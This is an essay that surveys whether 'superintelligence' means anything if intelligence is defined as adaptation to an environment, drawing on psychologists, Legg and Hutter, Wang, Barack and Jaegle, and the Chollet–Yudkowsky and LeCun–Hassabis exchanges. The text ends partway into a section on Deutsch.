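# Intelligence as adaptation, and whether superintelligence means anything without a specified task

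## Intelligence as adaptation, and the argument against superintelligence

Psychologists have defined intelligence as adaptation to an environment since the early twentieth century. The newer term "superintelligence" refers to a possible mind that is far more intelligent than human minds. The two ideas may not fit together. If intelligence is always success in a particular environment, then "this machine is more intelligent than any human" may have no settled meaning until someone specifies the task and conditions. Whether that is so is partly a philosophical question and partly a question about measurement.

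A chess engine can beat every grandmaster alive. A desert ant can leave its nest, find food on hot open ground and walk home without a scent trail. A doctor can work out why a patient has a fever. Asked which is the most intelligent, most people would pick the doctor, and would probably add that she can do many other things while the engine can only play chess. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on a list of activities that humans wrote. The doctor would do badly if she had to find food in the ant's desert and walk back without instruments.

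A *task* is a goal that an agent tries to reach in a stated setting, together with a rule for scoring success. A *task set* is the list of tasks used to compare two agents. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions and determines whether it succeeds, so a chess player's environment includes the opponent. *Context* means the conditions under which the agent does the task, such as its tools, time, money and prior training. *Adaptation* is a change in an agent that improves its success in its environment.

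Tasks can be narrower than their everyday names suggest. Chess, for example, includes both winning games and judging odd positions, and the same agent need not be best at both. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, after starting two pawns down. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that humans can judge better than Stockfish, another very strong engine. White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything, and Black can keep moving the king for the rest of the game, so a human sees a draw. Stockfish, which relies on deep search, rated White as clearly winning until the moves had played out.

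Context can also change a ranking. Legg and Hutter (2007) mention in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so they may seem less intelligent when tested with pictures than with odours. Prior training matters at least as much. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of psychologists, Colvin held that all mental testing assumes that test-takers have had a common opportunity to learn what is in the test. That is roughly true of children in one school, but it is hard to say what a common opportunity to learn would mean for an engine and a doctor.

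### A definition as old as intelligence testing

Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of a fundamental faculty of judgement, which he also called "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". William Stern, the German psychologist later famous for the IQ formula, finished the German text of *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* in October 1912. In it he defined intelligence as a person's general capacity to adjust his thinking consciously to new requirements, a "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". Rudolf Pintner, in the same symposium as Colvin, called it the ability of an individual to "adapt himself adequately to relatively new situations in life", and traced it to how easily the nervous system can change. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, held that the mind takes new experience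 into the schemata it already has and keeps modifying those schemata to fit what it has taken in.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions. Adaptation appears in those from encyclopedias, psychologists and AI researchers. Pei Wang's theory of AI and Robert Sternberg's theory of human intelligence are two later examples. Legg and Hutter extracted three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

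Colvin noticed an ambiguity in defining intelligence as adaptation to the environment. He said this notion is in one respect too broad because it includes instinct, and the adaptations of ants, bees and wasps seem to be almost entirely instinctive. The desert ant, for example, may be very well adapted to its environment without being good at adapting. Colvin preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn. Legg and Hutter raise the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They think the answer depends on time scale. Solving a hard problem at once may show only experience, while solving it eventually may require only trying a vast number of possible solutions. They settle on the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

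### What "superintelligence" and "AGI" stand for

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Good's machine has to beat the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence may fall short in a few domains. Bostrom's definition also leaves open which humans he means and whose interest determines the domains.

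In a critical lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, which is more specific about which humans are being compared. It describes superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks remarks that the definition needs "many domains" because machines have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

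Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually a lower bar than superintelligence. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) describes the field's aim as systems that can perform "any intellectual task a human being is capable of". Some other definitions set the threshold at a percentile of human performance.

People draw large conclusions from these words, so it matters what they compare. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That inference uses superiority at only one activity, so it does not depend on whether superiority at everything is well defined. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that many people expect AI to surpass human intelligence and transform its relationship with humanity, yet no one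 can clearly explain how wide the gap is or where AI now stands.

### The argument in four steps

None of the definitions of superintelligence above contains the word "adaptation". If we accept the psychologists' definition of intelligence, "more intelligent than any human" becomes hard to make sense of.

1. Intelligence is success in adapting to an environment.
2. Nothing counts as success until someone specifies an environment and goals.
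3. No set of environments, and no weighting of them, has a privileged claim to be the right one.
4. So "more intelligent than any human" has no definite content until someone names a task or a context.

Step 1 is a definition, so it is hard to attack or defend. Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, holds that such a definition cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for the purposes of science. Chen compares adaptation with definitions based on IQ test performance, complex problem solving, maximising reward, learning efficiently and the ability to predict, and favours a version of the prediction definition. Lewis Terman's older definition, the "ability to carry on abstract thinking", does not mention an environment.

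Some definitions of intelligence list capacities such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter reply that these capacities let an agent achieve its goals, and that intelligence is the *effect* of having them. But one could just as well use the word for the cause. If the cause were a single thing inside the agent that stayed the same in any environment, the argument against superintelligence would lose its starting premise. Whether such a thing exists is an empirical question that the choice of definition cannot settle.

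Step 2 looks much safer. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but they point out that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. They also show how much a judgment of intelligence depends on the goal. If survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, they write, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Weinbaum and Veitas go further and say that an agent can only operate intelligently once a goal has given it a perspective on its environment. They focus on how goals form, which they think the usual definition leaves out.

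The argument depends mostly on step 3. A *weighting* is a set of numbers that set how much each task counts towards an overall score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engine scores 10 out of 10 at chess and 0 at diagnosis, while the doctor scores 3 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on chess and 1 − *w* the weight on diagnosis. The engine's total is 10*w*, and the doctor's is 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*. The engine is therefore ahead whenever *w* is greater than 8/15, a little over one half. Anyone who gives chess more than that weight will rank the engine first, and the scores themselves are no reason to give it less. If we add a third task, finding the way home across open sand, a large enough weight on it will rank the ant first.

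Even people who want a single scale admit that this is a problem. Legg and Hutter note that different cultures emphasise different cognitive abilities, which makes a truly objective comparison of intelligence scores difficult and perhaps impossible. They say that how to weight performance in different areas is a fundamental question, and that they will have to address it in their own formal definition.

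One way to avoid choosing among goals might be to include all of them. Weinbaum and Veitas consider such a "universal goal" and dismiss it as absurd, because any actual sequence of actions that serves one part of it will damage another. This seems right for one agent pursuing every goal at once, but the objection doesn't apply if a researcher sets the agent many goals, one at a time, and averages the scores. The researcher would still need a reason to average in one way rather than another. Step 3 is the claim that no such reason exists, which is much stronger than the observation that nobody has agreed on one.

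### Three things "meaningless" could mean

People who accept step 4 sometimes say more bluntly that talk of superintelligence is meaningless. That claim can mean at least three things, some of which would undermine the concept of superintelligence much more than others.

The mildest reading is that the claim is *incomplete*. "Anna is taller" is also incomplete until we add "than Ben", which makes it true or false, but nobody concludes from this that height is an illusion. Ordinary IQ scores already include such a comparison, since they place a person relative to a larger group. On this reading, a speaker who says "superintelligent" needs to specify a task and a context, and doing so fully answers the objection. "Superhuman at chess", for example, is complete enough for most purposes.

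*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, defends the general word "intelligence" as meaningful. It argues that something about human brains lets people build particle accelerators, invent agriculture and write novels, which mice and chimpanzees cannot do, and that a label for this difference is useful even before anyone has a full theory of it. This is a fair defence of having the word, but it does not quite show that the word is complete without a specified task, because all the feats it compares are human ones.

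A second possibility is that the claim is complete but rests on an *arbitrary weighting*. One agent does have the higher overall score, but a different and equally defensible choice of weights would have reversed the order, as with the engine and the doctor. Human intelligence tests are a familiar case. Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, explain that the IQ tests most widely used in schools and clinics consist of many subtests, and that the overall score is a weighted sum of the results. Some psychologists take this sum as a stand-in for *g*, the general factor that accounts statistically for the positive correlations among scores on different tests, while others take it as only an average of separate abilities.

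Stern himself came to distrust the single number. He warned that a few highly correlated tests might cover only a small part of intelligence and miss other parts that compensate, and he noted that two people with the same IQ usually have very different profiles. In 1938 he conceded that the quotient might serve as "a first crude approximation". An IQ score still has meaning in the ordinary sense, but anyone who reads it as an average has to justify how its components are weighted.

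On the most radical reading, performances on different tasks have *no common measure*. Looking for better weights is then a mistake, because no number of correct diagnoses is worth any particular accuracy in finding a nest. One can still add up the scores, but the total measures nothing. Comparisons within a single task remain valid, such as that this engine plays better chess than that grandmaster, and only comparisons that add across tasks fail.

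The four steps do not support all of these conclusions equally. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that the claim is incomplete. Showing that any weighting is arbitrary also requires step 3. The radical conclusion, that there is no common measure, needs a further argument, because even given step 3, every weighting could be a legitimate way to measure intelligence, with none privileged.

### Which step each position disputes

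People who hold that intelligence exists only in relation to an environment accept every step of the argument, and they think its conclusion correctly describes how the concept of intelligence works.

A second group thinks that humans are specialists too, and that we should measure how quickly an agent gains new skills. They dispute step 1 because an agent can succeed in an environment thanks to what its makers built into it or what it inherited from its ancestors.

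Defenders of a universal scale accept that success requires environments and goals, but they dispute step 3. They propose counting every environment and deriving the weights from a general principle rather than from anyone's interests.

The remaining position disputes only the inference from the first three steps to step 4. Its defenders agree that a claim of superintelligence needs a list of tasks, but they think a broad list is enough, without weights. They rely on *dominance*, which holds when one agent does at least as well as another on every task in a set and better on at least one. A machine that dominated every human over the whole list would rank above them all under any weighting that gives each task positive weight.

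## The view that intelligence exists only in relation to an environment

An agent needs an environment to succeed at anything, but the strongest form of the argument against superintelligence also requires that the ability itself belong partly to the environment. Ranking agents by themselves would then leave out part of what made them succeed. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defends this view at length.

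They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck, and they ask what has this disposition. In their main example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, has to walk from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He turns at random, keeps out of the traffic and the river, and eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. Notto has the same illness but does much better because he carries a notebook to help him find his way. If he loses it, he does no better than Otto. Wotto, who is also ill, has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. With neither a notebook nor a street grid, he just wanders.

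Barack and Jaegle decide which things make up the intelligent system by asking which of them, taken together, have the disposition to produce the behavior. A battery, a wire and a socket together will light a bulb when someone screws it in. The battery alone won't, so it doesn't have the disposition to light bulbs. Similarly, if Otto can't find his way without a street grid or something like it, then the disposition to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan rather than to Otto alone. Barack and Jaegle call such a combination an *agent-in-context*.

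They raise what they call a profound objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. Otto might likewise have the ability to navigate and merely need streets to use it. They answer that a part of the surroundings belongs to the system only if it is specific to the type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do algebra, so the system includes the street grid but not the oxygen.

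This answer is not fully convincing. It implies that if Otto used his notebook for everything he did, the notebook would be too useful to count as part of the system. But where the system's boundary lies may not matter much. Even if the ability belongs to Otto alone, we can only measure how well he does in a particular city with particular tools, and that is enough to make rankings of intelligence questionable.

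### Fred and George

Suppose that Fred makes stone axes in the Mousterian culture of the Old Stone Age, and that George presses buttons to control an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has spent many years learning his craft and beats all his rivals. George is often inattentive, but the factory keeps running, and he makes far better tools than Fred does. A modern aptitude test would favour George, who went to school, while a test of the skills Fred needed would favour Fred.

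Barack and Jaegle argue that the traits that made Fred successful would not necessarily help him in George's world. Most people would bet on Fred if he and George both started there as infants, but that bet assumes that whatever made Fred successful is good to have anywhere. Fred got his apprenticeship because he came from the right family and would submit to authority for years, and he also needed very fine control of his hands. Those traits might do little for him in the year 3000, although his tolerance of failure and knack for selling might still help.

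This is a good reply to anyone who infers Fred's general ability from his axes, but the imagined experiment still makes sense. If we could raise both of them in many different worlds and Fred did better in nearly all of them, it would be natural to call him more intelligent. Whether people's abilities carry over in that way is an empirical question that the story doesn't settle.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is *incommensurable*, meaning that every measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. This is the radical reading of the argument, on which there is no common measure. They do allow comparisons when a researcher fixes the task, the context and the measure. Under those conditions, Otto with a notebook is more intelligent than Otto without one. On their account, an AI that gets a high average over a collection of test games has succeeded at one more specific task,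 getting a high average on those games.

Barack and Jaegle also claim that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. Someone might object that a machine could one day beat the smartest human at every task humans now do. Barack and Jaegle answer that building such a machine would change the context, because people would then live in a world that contained it. They think it would be uncharitable to compare the machine with people taken out of that world. But by their own rule, we could fix today's tasks and context and ask whether the machine beats people as they are now. It would, and that result would be meaningful. So their argument supports only the mild reading, that a claim of superintelligence is incomplete until the speaker specifies the tasks and context.

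Barack and Jaegle also describe a position between these two. They say that performance may have many dimensions, in which case agents have no single ranking until somebody chooses how to combine those dimensions. On this view, any weighting is arbitrary. They borrow an example from Crosby and Shevlin, who contrast a "Resilient Expert", fairly good at moderately hard tasks under many conditions, with a "Fragile Genius", brilliant under very few. Barack and Jaegle's case that performance depends on context is strong, but it seems to support this intermediate position better than the claim that no common measure exists.

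### One problem or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides of this dispute *realism* and *pluralism*. Realists hold that intelligence is one capacity on which we can rank all systems, while pluralists hold that it is many context-bound capacities with no common measure. They describe a spectrum between the two views and think that AI researchers often lean towards one without saying so. When larger models improve steadily on many tests, for instance, realists see progress towards a general intelligence, while pluralists see models getting better at those tests.

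Pluralists argue that the intelligence of two systems can't be measured on a common scale, because a fair comparison would have to judge each system together with the environment to which it adapted. Once we specify an animal and its environment exactly, only that animal fits the description, so we end up comparing it with itself. This argument probably proves too much, since it would also stop us from comparing two ants from neighbouring nests.

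The desert ant's navigation is a better argument. The ant finds its way home by *path integration*, keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. If, for example, it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, home is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or 50 metres in a straight line. This works very well on featureless ground. Oldenburg and colleagues say that it would be catastrophically bad in a forest, where obstacles block the straight line and landmarks are everywhere. Pluralists conclude that realists must accept either that there is no best way to navigate or that the best way depends on the context.

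Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem of planning a good path under uncertainty, and that only their methods differ. They can add that even if the best method depends on an agent's memory, time and energy, there is still a best method for those resources. Pluralists answer that human analysts impose the description "path planning" on the ant afterwards. On their view, the ant has no such problem, and the two are doing different things because they are different agents in different environments.

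The realists seem to be right about this case. Oldenburg and colleagues have the pluralist say that ants just follow chemical gradients, but path integration works without a scent trail. The sum that gives the way home is also the same for any traveller. Sailors without landmarks used it too, and called it dead reckoning. But solving the same problem doesn't show that ants and sailors share one capacity, and we can't infer from an ant's success at this sum how it would do at any other task that humans care about.

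Pluralists also point to the octopus, which does a large part of its neural processing in its arms. If the arms are partly autonomous, it is hard to say whether the intelligent thing is the brain, an arm or the whole animal. Realists reply that the process is what matters, and that it can be spread over many places. Pluralists object that this treats the body as a detail, when they think the body and its surroundings are part of intelligence. The octopus doesn't settle much by itself, because both sides can easily describe it.

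In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly stated the pluralist conclusion most bluntly, claiming that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. He pointed out that nobody has the evidence to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a single ranking with humans near the top.

But Kelly's premise doesn't fully support his conclusion. He thinks of intelligence as many kinds of thinking, each a continuum along which one mind can be further than another. A machine that was ahead of every human on every continuum would be smarter in a clear enough sense. His premise supports only the narrower claim that a single overall score depends on an arbitrary weighting.

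### Whether bacteria count

If any strategy that works in its own environment is intelligent, then bacteria are intelligent. Chen takes this objection from the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) and considers it serious. Requiring success in varied environments doesn't help much, because some viruses infect several host species and tardigrades survive both freezing and high pressure. Gignac and Szodorai add that birds rely partly on instinct to migrate successfully. Chen considers counting only adaptations that come from an individual's beliefs and desires, but rejects this as less exact and harder to test.

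Oldenburg and colleagues accept that, under pluralism, the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes between species, because almost every species alive today has strategies that work. They suggest comparing agents by other properties instead, such as how dangerous an agent is to other agents, how efficient it is given its body and environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. These properties are *relational*, meaning that they hold only with respect to a particular set of species. For example, a bacterium might be very dangerous to humans but harmless to oak trees.

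This is a reasonable answer for thinking about risk. Someone who worries about a powerful machine can ask how dangerous it would be to humans without first proving that it is intelligent. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that comparisons are meaningless. "Innovative compared with other agents" is already a comparison, and if we can make it between humans and machines, people will reasonably wonder why they can't call it a comparison of intelligence.

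Adaptation can also be defined more strictly. In *Intelligence as adaptation*, part of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes intelligence, in which an individual changes its behaviour because of its own experience, from evolution, in which a species changes through variations that do not come from experience and keeps the good ones. A population of bacteria that becomes resistant to a drug through chance mutations is therefore no evidence that any bacterium is intelligent. A single organism would count as intelligent only to the extent that it learns from what happens to it. Most of the bird's migration would not count under this definition, which also answers Colvin's complaint about instinct.

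### What Wang concludes about superintelligence

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient knowledge means the system has no ready procedure for the problem. Insufficient resources means it has too little time or memory to work everything out. By this definition, a calculator is not intelligent when it multiplies, because it has a complete method and enough time to carry it out. Chen reports a survey by Monett and Lewis (2018) in which 56% of the respondents, mostly researchers and AI engineers, endorsed Wang's definition, more than endorsed any of the eight others.

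Wang calls a system *instinctive* if its way of solving a problem never changes, and *adaptive* if experience changes it. A machine with a complete chess-playing method built in by its programmer would be instinctive, however well it played. An adaptive machine might start without any method for chess and learn one. Wang expects the instinctive system to be more stable and efficient in an environment that stays the same or changes predictably, and this advantage explains why ordinary software beats people at routine calculation. The adaptive system has an advantage only when the environment changes unpredictably, and even then it may fail.

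Wang thinks intelligence depends on effort rather than outcome. An intelligent system *tries* to adapt, guided only by its past experience, and because the future will differ from the past, it will sometimes get things wrong. So Wang doesn't quite accept the first step of the argument against superintelligence, which equates intelligence with success in adapting. A highly intelligent system could do badly because its world changed too quickly.

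He doesn't call superintelligence meaningless, however. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) suppose for the sake of argument that a system's total problem-solving ability at time *t* can be measured, and they call it *S*(*t*). They think intelligence is better measured by *S*′(*t*), the rate at which *S* is rising. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program scores 90 from its first day and never improves, while a child starts at 5 and gains 4 points a year. At ten the child scores 45, half the program's score. But the child's *S*′ is 4 points a year and the program's is zero, so the child is more intelligent by this measure.

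Wang, Liu and Dougherty argue that measuring current ability is less of a problem for people than for machines, because human babies start from roughly the same place. The original IQ formula divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 and had presumably learned faster than average. Machines can start from very different places, so it is hard to tell from a machine's score at one moment how it reached that level.

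Wang, Liu and Dougherty then compare four kinds of system:

- Traditional software has a fixed *S*, so *S*′ is zero.
- Most machine learning improves towards a ceiling, so *S*′ is positive but shrinks towards zero.
- The AGI that they hope to build would keep improving at a steady rate, so *S*′ would be a positive constant and *S* would have no ceiling.
- The machine that many people imagine when they talk about a technological singularity would improve faster and faster, so both *S* and *S*′ would grow exponentially.

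They have seen no convincing evidence that anyone could build the last kind. They expect AGI to exceed humans in total problem-solving score, but not on every task, because its senses, body and experience will be different. They propose that intelligence itself has an upper limit "not much higher than the human-level". A system would need a completely different and better way of thinking to go well beyond that level, and they know of no solid evidence that one exists.

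This argument that superintelligence is unlikely assumes that the word has a meaning. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that AGI research treats intelligence as one capability, while mainstream AI treats it as a loose collection. This view puts them much closer to realism than to pluralism. They support the mild reading for problem-solving, since a machine can be "smarter" at one task and not at another, but they support none of the three readings for intelligence itself.

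The proposed limit is also open to doubt. A limit on how good a way of thinking can be does not obviously limit how fast it can run. A machine might think much as humans do, but a thousand times faster, and so pick up skills far faster than humans. If intelligence is the rate at which problem-solving improves, that machine would be far more intelligent than humans. The limit is presented as a hypothesis, and its proponents admit that they cannot rule out a better mechanism.

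Others who define intelligence through adaptation also stop well short of the radical reading. Robert Sternberg's 2019 account of adaptive intelligence, as Chen reports it, ties all intelligent behaviour to some contribution to biological adaptation. That supports the first step of the argument. Combined with the second step, it implies that a bare claim of superintelligence is incomplete, but it gives no reason to think comparisons are impossible.

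David Gamez (2025) holds that intelligence depends on an agent's *umwelt*, the world as that agent senses it. A bat's umwelt, for example, is full of echoes that humans never notice. Yet Chen quotes Gamez as saying that a single number for intelligence requires adding up the results over all umwelts. Chen objects that nobody can list them all, so any actual sum will be biased towards the ones that people have tested. The sum also weights every listed umwelt equally unless somebody chooses other weights. Gamez's proposal therefore allows a common measure, though critics could call its weighting arbitrary.

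### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep learning software, argued against Good's prediction of runaway self-improvement on the grounds that intelligence is relative to an environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about this possibility since the 1990s, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

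Chollet claims that a mind is always part of a larger system and that nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent by itself. Yudkowsky replies that neither he nor Bostrom ever said problem-solving could happen without an environment. He is interested in how many environments one brain can cope with. He says human brains work even on the Moon because past experience is still a guide to the future there.

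Barack and Jaegle could answer that a person on the Moon has a suit, a rocket and many colleagues, so it was an agent-in-context that got there. That is true, but humans built the suit and the rocket, and octopuses have built nothing comparable. An account of intelligence has to explain why some agents can improve their own context so much more than others can. Barack and Jaegle do say that this power depends partly on the agent and partly on how much the environment lets it do, so even on their account something about the agent matters.

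Chollet next appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He infers that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky's answer, which he explains with coins, is the strongest part of his reply.

Suppose that a coin has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times. Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule for predicting such sequences, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

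(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. A simpler rule that always gives heads 0.73 is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule does almost as well on the first coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it adapts to the second coin too. A person can do better still by noticing patterns. If the sequence HTTHTTHTT continues, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability that approaches one third on every toss, while a person can predict each toss almost with certainty.

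If we count every possible sequence of heads and tails equally, none of these methods beats guessing 50-50. But someone who believed that all sequences were equally likely would still guess 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row. The actual world has regularities, and in worlds like that Yudkowsky can roughly rank the methods from less to more general.

Yudkowsky's order holds relative to the kind of universe we live in. He has not shown that generality is independent of the environment, and he doesn't claim to. But everyone we might want to compare lives in this universe, so choosing it as the reference is much less arbitrary than choosing chess or diagnosis. If a pluralist asks "intelligent at what?", Yudkowsky can answer "at finding the regularities that the real world is likely to contain". That doesn't settle whether anyone can turn the answer into exact weights.

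Chollet writes that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that the parts of the human brain that direct movement may be too rigid to control eight arms. But he points out that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them for, and expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

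He argues that evolution didn't select for brains that could develop without human company, because human company was always there. The children's failure shows that human brains need that company, but it doesn't show how much information the company supplies, or that an engineer couldn't build a mind that needs less.

Chollet also says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, so the environment must be holding intelligence back. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what is possible. It would be a mistake to infer that no human can build a rocket because the smartest chimpanzee can't.

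His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything humans had learned over centuries. He sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't do the same with reasoning in general. This last step is less secure than the rest, because a computer can simulate a game of Go exactly and with very little computation, and nobody can do that for a new drug or a war.

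Chollet concludes from this that improving an agent's brain alone cannot increase its intelligence much, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot increase a factory's output much. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must need a lot or acquire it slowly. Neither has proved his position, and how much experience a machine needs will depend on the task.

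Chollet's argument supports the mild reading of the case against superintelligence. He says intelligence needs a specific problem, and his main conclusion is about how fast machines could improve. His later remarks also fit this reading. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes an undated post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". We can compare ratios, and this definition allows a machine to come closer to the bound than humans do.

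Near the end of the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that a human may not be smarter than an octopus in any absolute sense. Humans still have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he thinks a similar gap between machines and humans would be worth worrying about whatever we called it. A pluralist can agree with all of this, since being dangerous to other agents is one of the relational properties that Oldenburg and colleagues would put in place of intelligence. Octopuses are at risk from humans whichever theory of intelligence is correct.

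## The view that humans are specialists and speed of adaptation is the measure

Chollet remarks that a human is specialised in being human. If every mind is good at only some tasks, perhaps we should compare humans and machines by how quickly they learn new tasks rather than by which tasks they can already do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human generality is an illusion, that AGI is therefore a flawed goal, and that researchers should aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) instead.

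One of their co-authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for years at Meta. He had made the first of these claims before, in a talk in Paris that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", and said Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence.

### Whether human generality is an illusion

Goldfeder and colleagues identify two reasons people call human intelligence general. An average educated adult can plan, walk, handle small objects, reason abstractly and make sense of what she sees. Humanity as a whole can also train specialists in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because people base the list of tasks on what humans do and then find that humans can do the tasks on it.

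Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is about as good at chess as a human can become, but a programmer can now fairly easily write a program that plays much better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They connect this with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. They argue that walking feels easy because our ancestors' survival depended on it, not because it is simple.

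"Good at chess" always means good compared with some group of players, though. Carlsen is good compared with people and bad compared with engines, which are just another comparison group. Perfect play would be an objective standard, but nobody knows what perfect play from the opening position looks like. The example does support the narrower claim that people can spend a lifetime adapting to a task, remain far below what is possible, and not find out until a machine does it better.

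LeCun also made a more general argument, in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine. This is a tautology, so it can't show that there are others. It does explain why introspection is poor evidence of generality, since a mind with large gaps might feel just as general as a mind with none. But people do discover some of their gaps. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which humans learned about by studying bats.

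### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a *Turing machine*, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any calculation that any computer can. He says that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He doesn't claim that humans have *universal intelligence* in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that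 a computer could simulate. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from.

Hassabis also accepts that Carlsen won't play chess perfectly with limited memory and limited time for each move, but finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and 747s at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain approximates a Turing machine, but say it wouldn't matter if it did, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

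The sliver is certainly tiny. A lamp with ten switches has 1,024 possible switch settings, and a rule for the lamp specifies whether it is on or off at each setting. There are 2 to the power 1,024 such rules, roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one of these is to memorise the lamp's state at all 1,024 settings.

But no person or machine can learn a patternless rule except by memorising it, so such rules aren't evidence that humans are specialised compared with anything else. Showing that would take problems with a pattern that some other system can find and humans can't, or can't find in a reasonable time. Chess is a decent example, and there may be many more, but we can't find out how many by counting possible functions.

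Hassabis's sense of "general" has the opposite weakness, because it ignores time and memory, which are much of what separates a good chess player from a bad one. Being able in principle to compute anything is a very low standard. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, since it will run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a learning program. Hassabis does ask for a system that can *learn* anything computable, which is a higher standard, but he doesn't show that human brains could meet it even with unlimited time.

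LeCun and Hassabis seem to agree on the facts about chess, but they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a mind could do with unlimited resources or what it does with the resources it has. Only the second sense is useful for ranking a machine against a person.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, also starts from Turing's result but draws a conclusion about superintelligence. In a January 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he argued that artificial minds will have the same range as human ones, meaning they will be capable of all the same types of thinking, including science, art and falling in love.

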